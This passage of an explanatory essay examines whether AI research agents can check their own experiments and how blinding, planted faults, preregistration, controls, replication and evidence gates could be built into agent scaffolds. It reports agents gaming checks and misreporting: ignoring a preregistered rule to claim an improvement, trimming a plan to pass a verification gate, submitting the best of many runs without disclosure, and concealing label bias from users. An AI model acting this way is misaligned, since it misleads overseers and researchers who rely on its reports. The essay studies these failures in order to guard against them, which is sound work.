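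Two experiments tested transfer to new kinds of problem. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics improved their choices among programs, but training on programs hardly helped with mathematics. The paper partly attributes this to the unit tests used for grading, which sometimes pass faulty programs and fail correct ones. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), training on school arithmetic solutions whose reasoning had passed checks raised accuracy on harder mathematics from 45.5% to 51.2%. The gains were smaller in geometry and combinatorics, where arithmetic checks reveal less.

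Reflection did much worse on an open-ended task. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to write questions for a reasoning test without copying existing ones. Reflection improved their results, but 85% of reflection attempts repeated the same kind of failure. Reasoning models improved by 3.6 percentage points and other models by 11.1. With so few sessions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

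Overall, the evidence supports a weak version of the first premise. Some checking skill carries over from mathematics and coding to experiments, especially where the same kind of check works in both.

### What a mathematical check has that an experiment lacks

A mathematics problem normally includes everything needed to judge a solution. Proof checkers such as Lean, which confirmed AI-written proofs in 2026, test whether each formal step follows from the rules. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove.

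A program verifier tests whether code meets a formal specification. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an agent trained with such a verifier raised its success rate from 17.2% to 36.6% on one of the suites used to test transfer to other verification languages. But an exact check doesn't guarantee that a model learns to check. Although the model's reward rose during training in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the researchers still had to find out whether the model had written better programs or exploited the reward's partial credit.

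An experiment differs in ways that matter for both checking and training:

- There is often no known right result against which to grade a check.
- Results vary by chance, so even a correct experiment can give a misleading number.
- Rerunning an experiment may take hours, while a model can recheck an equation in seconds.
- The error may lie in the data or equipment rather than in the text.

Suppose the agent with the leaf classifier checks its report as it would check a proof. It confirms that 342 correct labels out of 360 is 95% and that the conclusion follows from that number. Both checks pass, because the fault is in which photographs the test set contains.

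Some errors in experiments, such as the wrong order of steps in the leaf script, resemble errors in mathematics and code. The second premise is therefore true of the logical part of an experiment, but an agent also needs to know what to measure and when a number is suspicious.

Long projects may also weaken the habit of rechecking, so a model that rechecks a short mathematics problem may do so less often after days of code and logs. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), researchers removed the end of a model's reasoning and had the model continue, with or without a long input added to the conversation. With the long input, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens (pieces of words) in 46% of cases, compared with 21% without it, and used words such as "wait" less often.

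### Training agents on their own attempts

Luo and colleagues, who measured how many wrong solutions pass a terminal agent's own checks, also tried to train better checkers. A small "student" model worked on a task until it had a complete solution, right or wrong. A stronger "teacher", GLM-5.2, then took over in the same conversation and on the same computer, with instructions to check the solution, fix any faults and check again. The researchers kept only the runs that ended in a correct solution, removed the instructions, and trained the student to imitate only the teacher's part.

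They compared this with ordinary imitation, in which the teacher did the whole task and the student learned from all of it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on TerminalBench and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues not used in training.

| Student and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary imitation | Teacher checks student's attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
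| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, TerminalBench | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, SWE-bench | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

The new method gained 9.7 to 16.9 points on terminal tasks and avoided the large losses that ordinary imitation caused on SWE-bench. As in SCoRe, training on the student's own mistakes helped. The smallest student solved 33.3% of terminal tasks when it wrote the solutions that the teacher checked, and 29.2% when the teacher wrote them as well.

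These results also suggest that transfer is limited, since the average gain was 12.7 points on terminal tasks but only 1.4 on SWE-bench, even though both involve writing and testing code. Not all of the 12.7 points came from checking. The students' first solutions improved by an average of 5.5 points, and the net improvement after the first solution grew by the other 7.2.

The method needs a test that distinguishes correct final solutions from wrong ones, and open research questions have no such test. Developers could still use the method on experiments with known faults, such as a copied photograph they planted themselves.

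### Tests on data analysis and experiment design

Two studies from 2026 come close to testing the conclusion directly. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 425 statistical questions with real data and asked for a p-value for each, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to say whether the number of mutations in tumours was related to the tumours' purity. It noticed a few extreme values, but still fitted a straight line that depended on them and reported a relationship. A test based on ranks, which extreme values affect much less, showed no relationship.

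Miao and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on statistical tasks. A program generated the data for each task, so the appropriate analysis was known. The model learned first from worked examples that included checking a test's assumptions, then from rewards for a correct p-value and conclusion. Its success rate was 21% higher in relative terms than that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger general model, and it also beat GPT-5.4.

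This is evidence that practice in statistics can teach skills that general reasoning training misses. But the benchmark accepts only one reference analysis per task, and the small model may have learned which methods such tasks usually require. The benchmark also scores only the choice of analysis, so it can't show whether an agent would later find a mistake in its own work.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two machine-learning experiment plans is sounder. They took 1,858 plans from published papers and added one flaw to a copy of each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. Each model saw every pair in both orders. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of pairs, while guessing would score 25%. Human reviewers judged about 86% of the pairs valid, so even a perfect judge might not score 100%.

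A research agent usually has only one plan, with no sound version to compare it against. When Opus 5 scored each plan separately, it scored the original above the flawed copy in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When models saw both plans together, more reasoning improved accuracy for every model tested, which is some evidence that checking learned in mathematics and coding carries over to experiments. But the models often identified the flaw and then gave it too little weight. For example, one model preferred a plan that leaked information because the plan disclosed the leak.

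GPT-5.4 likewise saw the extreme values but still used the wrong test. In both cases the model detected the relevant fact but failed to recognise that it was decisive. A contradiction is enough to rule out a mathematical proof, but a researcher has to decide how much an imperfection in an experiment matters.

Newer models seem to be improving at research. Claude Opus 5.5 followed far more of the rules for honest papers than Opus 5 did, and reasoning models showed little of the blind spot for errors in their own answers. But developers change many parts of a model's training at once, so these results don't show that training on mathematics and coding caused the gains.

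### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair test would compare three copies of one model. The first would get extra training in checking mathematics and code, the second would get the same amount of training in solving the same problems, and the third would practise checking experiments with planted faults. All three would then check the same new experiments, some sound and some faulty, with access to the code and data.

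Researchers should plant the faults themselves, so that every copy faces equally hard ones. They should also confirm beforehand that every copy knows the relevant facts, for example that rotated photographs can cause data leakage. Separately testing the copies on experiments they had run themselves would show whether the skill extends to their own work.

Checking skill would have transferred if the copy trained to check mathematics and code found more faults in experiments than the copy trained to solve problems, without raising more false alarms. If only the copy trained on experiments did better, then checking experiments would need its own training. Reliably telling a detection rate of 60% from one of 70% would take about 350 faulty experiments per copy if each copy examined different experiments.

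## Scientific safeguards against self-deception, applied to agents

Training may help agents catch more of their own errors. Scientists have also developed procedures that limit the damage from a researcher's poor judgement. The physicist Richard Feynman (1974) warned in his Caltech graduation speech, *Cargo Cult Science*, that "you must not fool yourself—and you are the easiest person to fool".

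One of Feynman's examples was the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan measured it with falling oil drops and got a value slightly too low, because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later measurements rose gradually towards the right value instead of reaching it at once. According to Feynman, researchers who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a reason to reject it, and looked less hard when their number was close to his. This is one-sided scrutiny again, except that the researchers favoured agreement with Millikan rather than a high score.

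### Blind analysis

Blind analysis hides the result until researchers have settled how to analyse the data, so that they can't steer the analysis towards the answer they hope for. In an essay in *Nature*, Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter recommended having a computer add random noise to the results, shift them by a hidden amount or scramble the labels (Stanford News, 2015). Researchers can do more analysis after lifting the blind, but they have to report it as "post-blind" and therefore less credible.

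The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, by timing how fast the muon's spin turns in a magnetic field. The detectors' clock ran at a secret frequency, which added a hidden shift to the result. Only two people outside the collaboration knew the frequency, according to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022). *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the range of possible clock settings as 50 parts per million. That is about 400 times the final uncertainty of 0.127 parts per million, so the analysts could not tell whether their result agreed with earlier ones.

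Each analysis team also had its own secret shift. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) explains that a team chose a phrase, which a program converted into a shift that it did not display. The same phrase always gave the same shift, so the team could rerun its analysis and compare versions. After finishing their checks, the teams switched to a common secret shift to compare results. They removed it only after deciding to publish.

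Blinding needs a data manager who hides the outcome and an analyst who works without it, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out. For an agent, the data manager can be an ordinary program that replaces names with codes and starts a new conversation.

Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, tested blinding in drug research. Claude's task was to rank the 20 best drug targets among 100 genes for each of four cancers, using only the numbers supplied. It did this once with the genes' names and once with codes instead, and on average 16% of the top 20 changed. KRAS, a well-known cancer gene, ranked first under its own name and fifth under a code. When Claude saw the name, it cited existing drugs against KRAS, which were not in the data. Both lists contained the same number of approved drug targets, so there is no evidence that blinding made the rankings better or worse. Two runs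 of the same prompt would also differ somewhat, so part of the 16% may be chance.

Data can reveal what a code stands for. Cuccarese notes that a gene with mutations in 42% of colorectal cancers is recognisable as KRAS. An agent comparing two training methods might similarly recognise the new one by its running time.

Hiding a label from an agent is a more reliable safeguard than asking the agent whether the label influenced it. In *Value Leakage* (2026), agents graded mathematical proofs that carried the names of AI models. The names substantially biased the agents' choices, but the agents did not acknowledge this in their comments to the user.

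Blinding can also keep an agent from noticing an implausible result, as in the earlier experiment where codes replaced the gene names.

### Planted signals

A team whose search finds nothing cannot tell whether there was nothing to find or the search doesn't work. Physicists looking for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that pass through the Earth, tested whether their search worked by secretly adding fake signals to their detectors.

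On 16 September 2010, the LIGO and Virgo detectors recorded what looked like two collapsed stars merging. The scientists knew it might be a fake. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 7,000 years. The teams wrote a paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. In March 2011, they opened a sealed envelope and learned that a few colleagues had planted the signal, according to LIGO's account of the exercise.

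The possibility that a signal was fake affected how LIGO scientists treated the evidence, and gave them reason to doubt it whether they believed it was real or planted. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe scientists torn between expecting a Nobel Prize and going back to bed because the signal was probably planted.

The exercise also exposed two bugs in the software that created the fake signal. One made a neutron star and a black hole look like two black holes, and the other made the signal appear to come from the wrong part of the sky. In an earlier exercise, described in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), a data-quality rule rejected a planted merger signal because of seismic noise at one site. Planting a signal can therefore test the rules for discarding data as well as the search itself.

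LIGO tested its analysts by secretly adding fake signals to its data. A research agent can be tested similarly by planting a known fault in a copy of its project. For example, the scaffold can put test photographs into the training set and record whether the agent's audit finds them. An agent that knows about the planted faults may check more carefully than usual. The measured detection rate then applies to its ordinary work only if any experiment might contain a planted fault, just as any LIGO signal might have been fake.

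The agent must also be unable to look up the answer. According to a LIGO document, the project's injections were blind only "by convention", because any member willing to break the rules could find evidence of them. An agent with access to a project's version history could find a planted line in seconds, so the scaffold has to block access to both the history and the answer key.

### Preregistration and registered reports

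Researchers can also fool themselves by choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes a machine learning version of this, in which researchers try many ideas on a benchmark and publish only the most promising. If a new method has no effect and an agent tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

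Preregistration means recording the hypothesis and planned analysis, with a date, before the experiment. Researchers must do this for clinical trials. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes requiring AI scientists to register each hypothesis in machine-readable form before any simulation or laboratory test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template that also records the full prompts, the model version and the date of access, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

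In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result, so making the result look positive doesn't help the researchers get published. A scaffold could do the same for an agent by approving its plan in advance and accepting the report if the agent carries out that plan, whatever the result.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) used preregistration to test a research system. A coding agent running GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own questions about society and the environment, ran the studies on a laptop and wrote the papers. It had instructions to submit negative results as they were, and two of the five main results were negative or null.

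Fujimura registered a plan to do five runs and not count an earlier pilot. After seeing three results, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot and cancelled the last run. The paper discloses this as a deviation. The registration did not prevent the change, but it shows readers that they can set the pilot aside and judge the other four runs.

### Positive and negative controls

A negative control is a condition in which the effect should be absent, and it guards against crediting an effect to the wrong cause. In a positive control, a known effect should appear, and if it doesn't, the measurement may be too weak or broken. An agent that abandons an idea after seeing no improvement needs a positive control to know that its experiment could have detected an improvement.

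Feynman's favourite example was a 1937 experiment in which a psychologist named Young tried to train rats to enter the third door along from wherever they started. The rats kept returning to the door where they had last found food. Young made the doors look alike, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but the rats still recognised the door. They were using the sound of the floor, and could no longer do so once he laid the corridor in sand. Without the sand, an experiment meant to study learning in that corridor could have been measuring the rats' hearing instead.

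In one of Fujimura's runs, an agent used good controls but still drew a bad conclusion. The agent was testing whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to match wetlands with similar water conditions. As negative controls, it shuffled the summaries and changed the random seeds, and the results changed as much as they did with the real summaries. The agent had written a rule for this situation before seeing any results, but it ignored the rule in its draft abstract and reported an improvement from the summaries. After a reviewer objected, the final paper said that an improvement due to the summaries "was not established".

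A program could have applied the agent's rule automatically. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that faster analysis alone will mostly produce more positive results that look plausible, and that agents need experiments designed to challenge their hypotheses.

### Independent replication

Replication guards against results that depend on one team's luck, code or equipment. The Muon g−2 experiment built some replication into its analysis by using five teams and four ways of reconstructing particles from the detector signals.

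Earlier data contained a small unexplained effect whose size differed between two kinds of reconstruction. The physicists traced the difference to how one kind handled overlapping particles. The part of the effect common to both came from the detectors, whose sensitivity dropped briefly after each particle hit. Uncorrected, this drop would have shifted the latest results by 0.021 to 0.046 parts per million. Comparing the analyses helped the physicists find the fault in one kind of reconstruction, but they needed separate laser tests of a detector to verify the cause of the shared error.

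In Fujimura's system, a reviewer agent reran each study from its record before the authoring agent revised the paper. The reviewer ran on Claude Opus 5.5, which belongs to a different company's model family than the authoring agent's model. It reproduced the numbers in all five first drafts. It also made 40 criticisms, and the most serious concerned interpretation. For example, one abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. The authoring agents adopted 29 of the criticisms fully and 11 partly.

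This reviewer did not check the final versions. Two other AI models reviewed them, but without seeing the code, data or records. Fujimura ran no studies without the first reviewer, so the size of that reviewer's contribution is unknown. Fujimura also notes that rerunning the agent's own code is not an independent implementation.

How much a rerun can reveal depends on what changes:

| What the second party does | Errors it can expose | Errors it will probably miss |
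|---|---|---|
| Runs the same code with the same seeds | Invented numbers, missing files | Lucky seeds, faulty code |
| Runs the same code with new seeds | Lucky seeds | Faulty code |
| Writes new code from the plan, using the same data | Faulty code | Faulty data, a faulty plan |
| Writes new code and collects new data | Faulty data | A faulty plan |

### Making the evidence a condition of the claim

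Instructing agents to follow these safeguards may not be enough. The instructions in *Into the Unknown* required every number to match a log entry, but 114 of 135 papers still broke at least one integrity rule. A scaffold can instead block a claim until the evidence for it exists.

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested two gates for an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight small machine-learning tasks. Before any code runs, an approval gate requires a list of the files and measurements that would prove success. Afterwards, a verification gate checks that the run finished and the files exist. When the agent was only prompted to reflect on and criticise its work, it claimed success on all eight tasks, but Chen could verify none of these claims. With both gates, seven tasks passed verification, and the approval gate blocked the eighth. The gates added about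 two minutes to a total of 24.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. Logging was optional in the prompt-only version, so some tasks may have succeeded without leaving the evidence Chen looked for. Chen counts two false claims against a version with only the verification gate, although the gate blocked both according to the paper's own case descriptions. Each version also attempted each task only once.

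An agent can also pass a gate by reducing what it plans to report. In one task, the agent planned to report eight measurements, but its code produced only five. After the approval gate rejected the plan, the agent removed the three missing measurements from the plan instead of adding them to the code. Neither gate would have stopped the leaf experiment, which finished and left a file containing the number 95%.

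A claims ledger ties each number in a report to the output it came from. In *ScientistOne* (2026), the writing agent links every sentence that contains a number to a line in the experiment log, and a program checks that the number is within 5% of the logged value. Of 639 numbers in 15 papers, 627 passed, and a manual check found at most four real mismatches among the other 12. But a 5% tolerance is too loose for many comparisons. If two methods score 75.0% and 77.1%, the agent could swap the scores and still pass.

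Checking a number in an agent's paper requires tracing where it came from, because a wrong number can still appear in the agent's files. *Beyond fabrication* examined 256 numbers from papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that only searched for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. The paper's checker also compares the words around the number with the candidate source. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. It certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the others were traceable too, so a failed check is a reason to examine a number but doesn't prove that it is wrong.

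*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) extends the ledger to the wording of a claim. In its example, adjusting for body mass index reduced 10,041 statistical links to 8. Before the model writes any prose, the ledger fixes both numbers, records that the adjustment absorbed the effect, and permits only cautious language. This could help when an agent finds a serious flaw but leaves its headline claim unchanged, provided the ledger records the flaw.

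### A protocol for comparing two training methods

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a new training method improves the leaf classifier. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Fix the plan.** The agent writes that it expects both methods to score between 70% and 85%, and the new one to lead by 1 to 3 points. It will train each method with the same ten seeds and claim an improvement only if the 95% confidence interval for the average difference lies above zero. As a negative control, it will compare the standard method with itself, using ten more seeds. The scaffold stores the plan where the agent cannot edit it, dates it by its own clock and only then allows training to start.

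2. **Hide the labels.** A program trains the classifiers, calls the methods K and M, and adds one secret number to all of K's scores. An agent in a new conversation sees averages of 81.3 for K and 77.1 for M. It can spot failed runs and settle the analysis, but doesn't know which method is new or which is ahead. Since it can't judge whether the true scores are plausible, the program tells it only whether any score falls outside the expected range.

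3. **Plant faults.** Another program makes ten copies of the project and puts test photographs into the training set in five of them. The agent audits all ten. If it misses a fault, it has to improve its audit and face new plants. If it objects to an unaltered copy, someone investigates, because the objection may be a false alarm or a real fault in the experiment. Finding all five plants would be encouraging but not conclusive, since an audit that catches only 55% of such faults would do so one time in 20 (0.55^5).

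4. **Reveal the result.** The agent submits its final analysis, and the program removes the secret number. K was the standard method and scored 75.0%, so the new method leads by 2.1 points. If the ten differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is 1.5/√10, or 0.47, and the confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 3.2 points. The negative control shows a difference of only 0.2. The agent may explore further but must label anything it finds as post-blind.

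5. **Have someone else rerun it.** A person, or an agent from another model family, first reruns the code from the record. The reviewer then writes a new data split and scoring program from the plan alone and trains both methods again. If the lead shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.3, the agent cannot claim an improvement until someone has explained why.

The full protocol takes at least 50 training runs: 20 for the comparison, 10 for the control and 20 for the new implementation. A careless comparison takes two, so the full protocol makes sense mainly for claims that other people or agents will build on.

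### Where agents differ from human scientists

Blinding is much easier with agents than with people, who cannot forget a result they have seen. A scaffold can discard the conversation and give the data to a new instance. It can also run the same analysis blinded and unblinded to measure how much the labels affected it, as Cuccarese did.

Agents can also repeat experiments easily, which weakens every safeguard with a pass mark. An agent that keeps rerunning a failed experiment with new seeds will eventually pass by luck. *Beyond fabrication* describes a study in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. The Muon g−2 team, which collected data for six years, could not rerun its experiment this way. An agent's scaffold has to log every run and print the number of attempts beside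 the result.

An agent can also write its plan after the experiment and give it an earlier date. Even an honest agent may get the time wrong. In three of Fujimura's five runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura relied on records kept outside the research session instead. A trustworthy date is still not enough if the agent could have run the experiment before registering its plan, so the scaffold must also control access to the data and the computer.

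Replication by copies of one model is a weaker check than it looks because the copies miss the same errors. Blind analysis has a similar limit, since it was designed for researchers who know how to analyse their data but might favour one answer. An agent that doesn't know that splitting rotated copies of an image between the training and test sets causes leakage will make the same mistake with the labels hidden. Planting a fault of that kind could reveal what the agent doesn't know, but only if whoever chooses the faults knows about this kind of leakage.
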